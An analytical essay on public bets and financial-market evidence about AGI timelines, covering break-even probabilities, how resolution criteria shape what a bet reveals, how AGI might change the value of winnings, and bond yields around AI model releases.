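In April 2022 a LessWrong post claimed that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. They would win if AI passed at most one of seven milestones by a set date.

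Four of the milestones were test results. AI could score over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, over 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, or over 80% on the hardest coding problems in a collection called APPS. It could also win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another milestone was a single training run that used $1 billion of computing. The last two were a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed, and a Tesla that made less than one major driving mistake per 100,000 miles.

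Tomás B. took the even-money bet for 2026. Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, staking $1,500 against $500, so he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even and the sceptics needed 25%. Barnett wrote at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because he thought the odds more than made up for that. If his chance of winning was 40%, for instance, he stood to gain $300 on average. His stake therefore did not mean that he expected AI to miss the milestones by 2030.

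Barnett and Besiroglu conceded long before the January 2026 deadline. In mid-2022, after a Google model called Minerva scored over 50% on MATH, Barnett put his chance of winning at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. That December he announced shorter timelines in *Updating my AI timelines*. He conceded on 16 March 2023, although he did not think he had strictly lost yet, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. One of the winners confirmed that both men had paid. He had accepted early settlement on condition that he could return the money if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor".

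In his retrospective, Barnett wrote that he had misjudged how hard his tests were. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, he estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems were routine, and incorrect programs could pass the APPS checks. He had also set a training-cost milestone that AI companies would easily reach if they kept doubling their computing power every six months. He still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot. By one later commenter's count, AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics milestones but not the robot or Tesla ones.

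Barnett's AGI timeline did change, but by how much depended on what he meant by AGI. For AI that scores very highly on college exams, his median moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. For AI that radically transforms the human condition, it moved from about 2070 to 2047. He had always expected a large gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and losing the bet gave him little reason to abandon that view.

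Few people took the offer, though it turned out to favour the believers. A reader noted that dozens, if not hundreds, of LessWrong members with short timelines had seen it, and wondered whether the low take-up exposed a difference between "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". Barnett replied that few people had realised how weak some of the benchmarks were. Another reader had objected that the 2030 bet would tie up a believer's money for eight years to earn 33%, less than the expected return on an index fund. That would not explain why so few people took the 2026 bet, which paid 100% in under four years. But believers who hadn't studied the benchmarks had no particular reason to think even money was generous, so the low take-up is weak evidence that they were posturing.

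Besiroglu has since bet on rapid progress. According to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI could write number theory papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics* for at most $100,000 each. The odds were "3:1" in Besiroglu's favour. If that means he wins three dollars for each dollar he risks, as the same phrase did in 2022, his break-even probability is 25%.

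### What a resolution criterion does to the test

Benchmarks, exams and GDP are proxies: they stand in for AGI because bettors can check them. A bettor's chance of winning on a proxy is

(chance of AGI × chance of meeting the criterion if AGI arrives) + (chance of no AGI × chance of meeting it anyway).

The challenger wants to test a belief about when AGI will arrive, but the bet also depends on beliefs about benchmarks. The April 2022 post put the chance of extremely dangerous AI at a little over 30%. Suppose its writer also thought that such an AI would have a 90% chance of passing two of the seven milestones. To accept the 2030 bet at a break-even of 75%, he would also need to think AI had about a 69% chance of passing two milestones if extremely dangerous AI did not arrive. He could reject that 69% without giving up his 30%. A commenter similarly objected that a person who claims 30%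 can't be expected to accept a bet that needs 70% on a related claim. Barnett answered that the milestones fell so far short of AGI that a believer should consider them much more likely than AGI itself.

Barnett's answer would justify offering a different bet. If AI must pass a milestone on the way to AGI, anyone who gives AGI a 30% chance must give the milestone at least 30%. Refusing a small bet on the milestone that breaks even at 20% would then cast doubt on their 30% figure. Accepting would show very little, since they might expect AI to pass the milestone and then stall. If the criterion is harder than AGI, accepting is the informative response, because anyone who gives the harder achievement a 20% chance must give AGI at least 20%. Someone who refuses may simply think AGI will arrive without that achievement.

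Believers can also disagree about whether a milestone lies on the way to AGI. The writer of the April 2022 post, who had by then retracted it, said that only the MMLU and APPS milestones seemed likely in the scenario he had imagined, though those two would have been enough to win him the bet. He thought an AI could become dangerous through extremely capable software engineering while its understanding of the physical world barely improved, so it might never drive a car or stack plates.

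A bettor can also win a bet on a proxy for AGI even if AGI doesn't arrive. Vasco Grilo, who has repeatedly offered bets against short timelines, and the researcher David Manheim agreed a bet on whether US unemployment would reach about 8%. Manheim wins if it does, at odds of about two to one, so he would break even on average if the chance were one in three. He said his pessimism came partly from shorter AI timelines and partly from US economic policy and the rising risk of recession. Someone who thought AGI was fifty years away but expected a bad recession could have taken his side. Manheim also said the terms were close to fair by his own estimate and that he was betting mainly to put his views on record. A commenter replied that other people learn more from bets when both parties think they have a clear advantage.

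Karnofsky wins his bet with Caplan if world output reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it, because he suspects AI will change the economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be good. Quadrupling in twenty years takes growth of about 7.2% a year. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan notes that Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every previous twenty-year period. Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war halved output, whatever AI had done by then.

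Because official statistics are a weak measure of output, the parties made Caplan the judge. He has to decide whether it is "plausible" that output crossed either line, and he promises to count production that official figures leave out, such as things that autonomous AI systems build in space. Karnofsky must therefore trust his opponent, although "plausible" is a lower bar than "probable". If Caplan dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet resolves, nobody pays, and a backup judge only names the winner. Taylor lists a simpler bet, in which Michael Druggan and an opponent each staked $1,000 on whether Litt will say at the end of 2030 that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. These bettors are predicting one mathematician's opinion as well as the progress of AI.

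### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage took the ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* from lists that Marcus had drawn up for earlier proposed bets on AGI, leaving out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They would expect ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks: following an unseen film, following a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are writing books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays that could win an Oscar, making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

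Brundage wins if AI manages at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them require prize-winning work, so AI must do at least one of those even if it manages the other seven. A reader of the announcement remarked that these three go well beyond AGI and verge on superintelligence. Someone could sincerely expect AI to do most office work by 2027 and still refuse Brundage's side because they doubted it would write a great novel. Since the criterion is so demanding, Brundage's acceptance is strong evidence that he expected AGI by then.

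Brundage needed a credence of about 91% to break even. At 95%, he would have gained $900 on average. In January 2025, 54 forecasters answering *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the prediction site Metaculus gave him a 17% chance of winning, and at that probability he would lose more than $16,000 on average. Forecasters on the same page gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030, so they evidently expected it to achieve the easier ones.

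The same odds reveal almost nothing about Marcus's beliefs, because he would expect to profit as long as he put the chance of Brundage winning below 91%. Even someone who thought there was an 80% chance that AI would do eight of the tasks should have accepted Marcus's side. The two men added a note to the announcement asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Other evidence suggests that his credence is much lower. Marcus wrote in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. A bet would test that claim only if the terms were much worse for him. If he agreed to risk $18,000 to win $2,000, for example, he would show that he put his chance of losing below 10%.

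Some bettors avoid this problem by publishing their credences next to the terms. Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) did so in *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, which covers a bet on a crash in the AI industry. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, and his opponent gave him about 4%. Stating these figures risks no money, but readers can compare them with the odds to see whether each man's stake is consistent with what he claims.

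The bet between Marcus and Brundage is also less costly than it looks, because both men promised, in a footnote to the announcement, to give their sums to charity whoever wins. The outcome determines only who picks the charity. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to a charity of Marcus's choice does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $4,000, and winning would gain him $400. He would still need a 91% chance of winning to break even. But if he privately put his chance at 50%, pretending to be confident would cost him $1,800 on average, compared with $9,000 if the stakes were ordinary cash. Giving away $20,000 is a sacrifice, but Brundage makes it whether or not he believes his forecast, so it doesn't test his sincerity.

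Judges will settle the bet after 2027 by deciding whether the tasks are technically feasible with modest resources, which the two men put at around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. An AI can count as able to do a task even if nobody has given it that task. Ten completely separate systems would not be enough. After Litt raised concerns about the mathematics task, the parties limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, with a suggested test of 20 successes in 20 papers.

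At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks and that perhaps none had been solved. Taylor independently agreed that AI had not done four, and thought it could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task. In mid-2026, *hurtling through 2026* used two AI models, Sol and Fable, to score a set of forecasts. Both models agreed that AI could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as the best existing ones. That isn't one of the ten tasks, but the result suggests that long creative works were still difficult for AI. Neither Marcus nor Brundage appears to have published a later count, and a score from December 2025 is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do two years later.

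Marcus has also made an argument that could complicate a win for Brundage. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that general intelligence means coping flexibly with new situations, so success on a fixed set of tasks is not enough to establish it. The bet's ten tasks, listed in advance, are such a set. But Marcus agreed in 2024 that completing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality, and the terms bind him even if he no longer finds that evidence convincing.

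### Fifteen per cent growth in a year

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll 2026) records terms that the parties negotiated on X over two days in August. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier. The wager consists of three separate bets, each at four to one. MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll, and Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

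The break-even probability of 20% is a lower limit on the credences of the fast-growth side and an upper limit on those of Moll and Ho. Moll's document doesn't give anyone's actual credence. If MacAskill wins, Moll sends the $40,000 to a charity MacAskill chooses that works on AI safety or related risks, whereas the other two bets pay cash. MacAskill's break-even is therefore 20% only if he values a dollar given to that charity as much as a dollar of his own.

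The previous-peak clause, which Moll posted, keeps a post-recession recovery from counting as explosive growth. Suppose GDP per person falls from 100 to 88 in a slump and rebounds to 102 a year later. It has grown almost 16% in a year but is only 2% above the old peak, so the fast-growth side would not win. MacAskill posted a clause that protects his side by requiring output to be divided by the number of humans, even if statisticians start counting AI systems as part of the population. Without it, an economy full of AI workers could grow enormously while output per "person" fell.

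A person can expect AGI well before 2034 and still reject these terms. Someone who gives AGI by 2032 a 50% chance, and thinks there is a 30% chance it would bring 15% growth by the end of 2033, would put their chance of winning at only 15%. The criterion also excludes fast growth below the threshold. If output per person grew 12% a year for five years, it would rise 76% in total, but the sceptics would win.

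Anthropic's economists have modelled how AI could affect growth by 2030. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, in one scenario AI can do half of all knowledge work by then, but GDP is only 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. Growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme scenario, in which AI does nearly all knowledge work on its own and businesses adopt it rapidly. Even that might not meet the bet's threshold, which is 15% growth in output per person. If the population grew by 0.5% a year, total GDP would have to grow by about 15.6%.

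Barnett, for example, separates AI progress from economic growth. Taylor quotes his 2025 prediction that US growth would not exceed 15% in any year to 2029, although Barnett expected the *AI 2027* scenario to look roughly correct "based on vibes" until around then. To win his 2023 wager with Caplan, Barnett needs world growth to reach 30% in a single year by 2043.

All sums in the August 2026 bet rise with consumer prices, so a $100,000 debt will keep its purchasing power until settlement. But the prize could still become small relative to incomes if the economy grows many times over. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan dealt with this by setting the stakes as fixed amounts of S&P 500 shares, since $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right.

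The parties also chose not to put the stakes in escrow, so everyone can keep their money invested. Locking it up without interest until early 2034 would have raised the fast-growth side's break-even probability from 20% to about 27%, if that side could have earned 4% a year above inflation elsewhere. The drawback is counterparty risk, the chance that the loser will not or cannot pay. If Albanie thought there was a one-in-four chance that Ho would fail to pay, Albanie's break-even probability would be 25%. The document describes the bet as an honour commitment backed by reputation. Well-known participants therefore have a reason to pay, but someone who owes $200,000 may not have it.

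### Offers that reduce to one question

After publishing its scenario, *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project invited sceptics to propose bets. A follow-up post announced the first bets it had confirmed from many offers, with Basch and Kulveit. Basch's bet is about a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. In April 2025 the group's rough median for this milestone was 2028, so an even-money bet on the end of 2028 was close to break-even by its own forecast. The group therefore expected to lose little by betting $100, and its acceptance showed only that its published median was probably not a large exaggeration.

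The coder bet is also hard to judge from outside. The group forecast when a leading company would develop such a system internally, which could happen months before it told anyone. Guillermo Rauch, the agreed judge, will have to rely partly on what companies disclose.

The Kulveit bet compares *AI 2027* with *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older scenario by Kokotajlo. As published, the AI Futures Project gets $800 if the new scenario proves as accurate as the old one by April 2028, and Kulveit gets $100 if it does not, so the group breaks even at a probability of about 11%. But the same post calls the eight-to-one odds "criminal" and says the group is basically giving money away to Kulveit. Either its writer thought even 11% was too optimistic, or the two sums were swapped and the break-even probability is 89%. These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about the group's confidence. The judges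 will come from a list of three people and the top three AI systems at the time.

The group complained that most of the offers it received came down to "will there be an intelligence explosion in 2027-2028 or not?" An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve AI. If the group accepted ten $100 bets that all depended on that question, it would win or lose them together, as with a single $1,000 bet. Pretending would cost ten times as much as with one $100 bet, but an observer would learn almost nothing more about the group's calibration. A sincere forecaster could also have reason to stop accepting bets, since each one would add to the same risk.

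By 2026 the group's expectations had moved toward the sceptics. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the group judged progress to be running at about two-thirds of the pace it had expected, and moved its likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Taylor quotes a median of May 2031 from Lifland for an automated coder, more than two years after Basch's deadline. If Lifland holds the same view of the superhuman coder, he would now prefer Basch's side at even money, though that is no reason to doubt that the group meant its forecast in 2025. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research than *AI 2027* projected, with the gap growing each month. That evidence favours Basch, but he has not yet won the bet.

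The AI Futures Project asked for conditional bets instead, of the form "if there's an intelligence explosion in 2027 - 2028, X will happen". Such bets would test more of the scenario's details, such as whether China falls behind, but both parties would get their money back if no explosion occurred. A sceptic who gave an explosion a 2% chance would have little reason to negotiate terms that would almost certainly never apply. Someone who privately expected no explosion could also accept dozens of these bets at almost no cost, because they would lose nothing if they were right.

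## What winnings are worth if AGI arrives

Most of the break-even probabilities worked out so far assume that a dollar is worth as much to the bettor if AGI arrives as if it doesn't. But AGI might kill the bettor, make everyone rich or wipe out the bettor's salary, and each of these would change what the winnings are worth. Let m be the value of an extra dollar to the bettor if AGI arrives by the deadline, divided by its value if it doesn't. If m is 0.1, ten dollars after AGI are worth as much to the bettor as one dollar without it.

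Suppose a believer with credence p risks A dollars to win B dollars if AGI arrives. Winning adds p × m × B to the expected value of the bet, and losing subtracts (1 − p) × A. The bet is worth taking only if the first amount is at least as large as the second. In terms of the break-even probability, A ÷ (A + B), the believer should accept bets only up to

pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p).

If m is 1, this limit is p, as in the earlier examples. For someone who gives AGI a 50% chance, the limit falls to 9% if m is 0.1 and rises to 75% if m is 3. If m is zero, the limit is zero, so this person should refuse to risk one dollar to win a million.

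Expressed as odds, the limit equals the person's credence multiplied by m, so a credence of 50% with an m of 0.1 gives a limit of one to ten, or 9%. A critic who found the exact limit through repeated offers would therefore learn only the product, not the credence or m separately. A limit of 25% fits someone who holds a credence of 25% and values money equally in both cases. It also fits a credence of 50% with an m of one third, 80% with an m of one twelfth, or 5% with an m of a little over six.

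Statisticians and economists knew of this problem long before anyone bet on AGI. In 1988 Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed that bets and scoring rules can both give distorted probabilities when a person's fortune already depends on the event. The economist Edi Karni has spent much of his career studying state-dependent utility, where the value of money to a person depends on what happens, and what else an observer would need to know to recover the person's probabilities.

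A bet against AGI has the same weakness. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance, has an m of 0.1, and is offered a bet that wins $100 if AGI doesn't arrive and loses $400 if it does. The possible win is worth $50 to them on average. The possible loss is equivalent to only $20 on average, because they would lose the money only if AGI arrives, when each dollar is worth a tenth as much to them. They should therefore bet against AGI even though they think it is as likely as not. Conversely, someone who gives AGI a 10% chance and has an m of 3 should bet on it at any break-even probability up to 25%.

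The 20% bound on the beliefs of Moll, MacAskill and the other parties to the August 2026 growth bet therefore holds only if their values of m are close to 1. That is plausible, because the bet pays out early in a boom, when a winner whose income has kept pace with output is only about 15% richer. If his utility is logarithmic in money and output would otherwise have grown 2%, his m is about 0.89, and he needs a credence of 22% instead of 20% for the bet to be worth taking.

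### Extinction, abundance and lost wages

A bet settled after human extinction has an m of zero. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that m could also be zero in a post-scarcity economy, because an extra dollar would add nothing if everyone could already consume as much as they like.

Less extreme abundance lowers m gradually. With logarithmic preferences, someone who can consume ten times as much values an extra dollar a tenth as much. If the economy grows by 30% a year for ten years, the average person ends up about eleven times richer than with 2% growth, and m is about 0.09. After one year of such growth, m is still 0.78. A believer who expects abundance should therefore care a lot about whether a bet pays when AGI arrives or ten years later. These figures depend on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Under the assumption in Andrews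 and Farboodi's main calculations, m after ten years would be below 0.01.

AGI could also raise m. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models wages as AI takes over tasks. As long as some essential tasks need people, workers move to those tasks and remain highly paid. Once AI can do everything, and can expand to fill all the available computing hardware, total wages become negligible compared with income from capital. Someone who lives on a salary would then depend on savings. If their consumption fell to a third of what it would have been, an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to them under logarithmic preferences. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households receive income from automated labour in proportion to the wealth they hold when the technology arrives, which gives people another reason to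 want money at that moment. Both effects would raise m for the translator who hedges by backing an early date she thinks unlikely.

Winnings paid after AGI arrives can be worth nothing to a donor, even one who expects to be alive and comfortable. Someone who wants money only to prevent an AI disaster has no use for winnings that arrive too late to prevent it.

The table gives the highest break-even probability at which a believer should accept a bet, for two levels of credence.

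| If AGI arrives, the bettor expects | m | Limit at 50% credence | Limit at 20% credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or a missed deadline for donations | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| To consume ten times as much | 0.1 | 9% | 2% |
| No change in what money is worth | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| To consume a third as much | 3 | 75% | 43% |

Few people are certain which of these outcomes would follow, so their m is an average. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it arrives, has a 20% chance of causing extinction, a 50% chance of making her ten times richer and a 30% chance of cutting her consumption to a third. Her average m is 0.95, almost the same as if AGI didn't change the value of money, and nearly all of it comes from the 30% chance of poverty. If she put extinction at 50%, riches at 40% and poverty at 10%, her m would be 0.34, and with a 50% credence in AGI she should refuse any bet on AGI that breaks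 even at a probability above 25%. Two sincere people with identical timelines can therefore respond differently to the same offer because they disagree about what would happen after AGI.

This gives a pretender an excuse, since anyone can claim that money won't matter after AGI. A critic can compare the excuse with the speaker's other conduct. Someone who refuses every bet for this reason, but bargains hard for shares that they can't sell until after their own median year for AGI, is acting as if money will still matter then. (A believer could reply that they expect to sell the shares just before AGI, but they could sell a bet too if there were a buyer.) Conduct that fits the excuse is also weak evidence of belief. A reader of the blog Strange Loop Canon had met people who proudly said they weren't saving for retirement because of AGI, and noted that people have always found thin excuses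 for not saving.

### Stakes other than cash

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, raised the donor's problem in 2020. He wrote on LessWrong that he put roughly a 50% chance on passing a "point of no return" by 2030, after which it would be too late to change how AI turned out. Money was valuable to him only before that point, so a bet that paid out afterwards was worth about nothing to him at any odds. When a reader asked whether he would still want money for himself and his family if the decline was slow, he answered that he would probably get by fine.

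Being paid in advance didn't appeal to Kokotajlo either, partly because an ordinary loan would be cheaper. He already had enough money to continue his research, and thought he could do much more good only with a great deal more. He wanted knowledge and help, and doubted that he could buy either. He therefore had a reason to refuse cash bets on a forecast he sincerely held. If he still saw money this way in 2025, he presumably joined his group's $100 bet with Basch for publicity or goodwill.

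Kokotajlo proposed three trades in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), each with someone who expected AGI later than he did. In the first, he would pay the other person now, and they would promise that if they later came round to his view, they would publicly admit he had been right and give him a platform. In the second, he would pay for a recorded two-hour conversation about timelines and the right to one more. In the third, the other person would spend a share of their working hours for five years on projects he chose, and he would then spend the same share of his hours on their projects for the rest of his life.

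Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with longer timelines, replied to all three. He would accept the first, but said he would acknowledge Kokotajlo's foresight without being paid. Kokotajlo had already noted that the person who promises the admission also decides whether it is due, and has an incentive to decide that it isn't. Shah was reluctant to accept the second because he expected that neither of them would change his mind. He priced time spent on something with no impact at $1,000 an hour, so the four hours would cost at most $4,000, and Kokotajlo said he might pay that. But Shah also said he would probably have the conversation for free once he was less busy, and another researcher, Neel Nanda, offered to talk without payment, so paying for the conversation would show little about belief.

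The labour swap would have been the best test of sincerity. Someone who claimed to expect AGI soon but privately expected it in forty years would be promising decades of work in return for five years. A sincere believer would expect to have much less time to return the work, and would value help most before 2030. Shah refused because he thought he would have 10 to 100 times less impact on research he didn't find promising. Kokotajlo had expected the trade to be too much to ask. Trading labour avoids the problem of what money is worth after AGI, but work is worth much less when the person doing it disagrees with the project.

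### Bets on protective policies

In 2026 Simon Lermen suggested that people who expect an AI catastrophe should bet on events that make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on data centres before 2030, a federal AI safety law, or a meaningful agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. They would win money if the policy passes, when they expect to live long enough to enjoy it, and lose money only if it fails, when they expect to die sooner.

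Suppose someone gives a moratorium a 10% chance and thinks money would be worth twice as much to them if it passed. By the formula, they should be willing to bet on it at a break-even probability of up to 18%. Anyone who thinks the moratorium unlikely could take the other side, whether or not they are optimistic about AI.

A reader objected that it is hard to tell in which world money is most valuable. Extra money does little to reduce the danger if excellent policies pass, because the danger is over, or if no policy comes close to passing, because the situation is hopeless. Money would do the most good in between, perhaps if modest policies pass or a strong one narrowly fails, so a donor might not know whether to bet for or against the moratorium. Lermen said he had been thinking of money to spend on oneself. Even so, policies that allow people to build a safe superintelligence might lead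 to abundance, in which only a few prestige goods are scarce and money matters less.

Another reader pointed out that a $100 bet on a moratorium gives anyone who can block it a $100 incentive to do so, and ties up money that could have supported the campaign for it. The incentive is negligible at $100, but a donor who hoped to bet millions would have to take it seriously.

The proposal is a rather weak test of sincerity about timelines. A person who buys the moratorium bet at 18% may have an m of 2, or may think the moratorium has an 18% chance of passing. A lobbyist who knows how Congress is likely to vote would buy it for reasons unrelated to AGI. If many worried people bought it, the price would also become a worse forecast of whether Congress will act.

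### Interest rates as a bet that everyone makes

Financial markets involve far larger stakes than any of these bets, and traders don't have to agree on a definition of AGI. In a January 2023 post, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates show investors do not expect transformative AI soon. By transformative AI they meant technology that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines it as AI that either pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

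Their argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither has someone who expects to be dead. If many people think either way, fewer of them lend, and borrowers have to offer more. For growth, Chow and colleagues use a standard equation,

r = ρ + σg,

in which r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how much people discount the future, including for the chance of dying, g is growth, and σ measures how much people want their consumption to stay even over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

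Their model then adds uncertainty by using smoothed yearly probabilities of transformative AI from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which rise from 2% before 2030 to 4% after 2036, and assuming a 15% chance that the technology causes extinction. This gives a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would make the 30-year rate 13 percentage points higher. The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and the real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that either transformative AI is probably not close or investors are badly wrong, in which case believers can make a fortune.

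Rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought monetary policy probably explained most of the rise from its pandemic low, and that the rate was nowhere near what investors would demand if they shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco. The rate has risen about 1.15 points since the end of 2022. In the 2023 model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points, so the rise could include a modest change in investors' expectations for the 2040s. But if the model is right about how people would respond, the rise is far too small for investors to be expecting a 50% chance of explosive growth within five or ten years.

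That proviso depends on m. A bond pays the same amount whether or not AGI arrives, so the possibility of AGI multiplies the bond's value by pm + 1 − p, the denominator of the formula for bets. Suppose all investors give AGI a 10% chance within ten years. If they expect money to be worthless afterwards, m is 0, and a ten-year bond loses 10% of its value and its yield rises by about one percentage point a year. If they expect to lose their wages and m is 3, the bond gains 20% and its yield falls by about 1.8 points. If m is 1, the yield doesn't change. The two economists' extremes, explosive growth and extinction, both have a low m, so both imply high interest rates.

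Caleb Maresca of New York University has built a model in which the lost-wages case prevails. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes his abstract, which reports that growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in 2023 and thought it would only dampen the effect. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect the wishes of whoever has the most wealth, and that the economy could not grow by 30% a year without broad benefits. Growth of 11% is well below that, so Maresca's result doesn't directly contradict the second argument, but he does show that investors could expect very fast growth without interest rates rising.

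### Whether a believer has a trade to make

Chow and colleagues advised anyone with short timelines to bet that interest rates would rise. Existing bonds lose value when rates rise. A fund of long-dated inflation-linked Treasury bonds would lose about 60% if rates went up by three percentage points, and someone who had bet against the fund would gain that amount. Chow and colleagues also suggested borrowing, which people with short timelines can do without waiting for anyone else to agree.

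One reply to their post argued that well-informed believers would not make the bond trade. Bond prices fall when ordinary savers save less, and moving the world's interest rates would take something like tens of millions of people. A few rich investors could spend more without visibly affecting rates. So a trader who correctly expects AGI in 2030 profits only if the general public comes to expect it too, early enough for the trader to spend the gains. An extreme case is a machine that pays $100 the day after AGI makes money worthless. Nobody would want to own it on the last day money has value, so nobody should pay for it any earlier, except in the hope of finding a more foolish buyer.

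Suppose a believer gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and thinks that, if it does, there is a 20% chance that interest rates will jump three points early enough to use the money. If a bet on that jump would return 60%, the believer has a 10% chance of a 60% gain, which averages 6% over the decade before the cost of keeping the position open. A sincere believer could easily decide that this isn't worth the trouble. For someone who put the chance of other investors noticing in time at 80%, the average gain would be four times as large.

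Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that a believer who refuses the trade must expect AI to take over very suddenly and also doubt that investors will see it coming. Strange Loop Canon similarly argues that someone who takes no position must think they are right but can't convince anyone else in time. That is an awkward position for people who regularly try to persuade others. The blog's writer at first suspected that the believers' excuse was wrong, but he came to accept it for those who expect catastrophe without any visible warning, because they have no bet available. He adds that even investors who expect some warning can go bankrupt while they wait for others to agree.

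Some believers found a trade that paid before AGI. When Kokotajlo asked his question in 2020, a reader suggested Nvidia, a chip maker then worth about $360 billion. The reader doubted that its shares were cheap and found it hard to give Nvidia more than a 15% chance of becoming the world's largest company within ten years. Investors who bought the shares made a lot of money. In the debate over interest rates, another participant said that many of the investors he knew who expected transformative AI soon were buying AI shares instead of betting against bonds, because the returns were better and they thought property rights might survive AGI.

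Their purchases are evidence that they expected AI companies to become more valuable, but don't show much about when they expected AGI. Someone who thinks AI will be a useful and profitable office tool for the next fifty years would have bought the same shares. Chow and colleagues avoided share prices because extinction would make shares worthless while rapid growth might raise their value, so the overall effect of short timelines is unclear.

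### Bond yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi asked whether investors change their minds about AI when they see a new model. The July 2026 revision of their 2025 study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Average yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The original version, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell.

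To separate good news about AI progress from bad, they used a Metaculus forecast of when general AI will arrive. The median date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell around the first group and didn't change significantly around the second. Because 30 events is a small sample and other news also moves bond prices, they compared the results with thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability of declines as large as those around the 17 releases occurring by chance was under 1% for a window of 15 trading days either side of the release and 4% for 30 days. Dropping any one, two or three releases did not reverse the pattern. The evidence for all 30 releases together is weaker, and at the longer window it isn't statistically significant after the same correction.

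Yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts for news that transformative AI is closer. Andrews and Farboodi calculated how much investors' beliefs would have changed if the standard model held. Each release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of annual growth or nearly three points of annual risk, which the two economists find surprisingly large.

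They also devised a way to exclude futures in which money is worth nothing. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day are both worthless in those futures, so a change in the probability of such a future changes both prices by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change around model releases for bonds maturing in nine years or more, though the evidence is only marginally significant at some maturities. So investors were changing their views about futures in which money still has some value, not merely becoming less worried about extinction or less hopeful of paradise.

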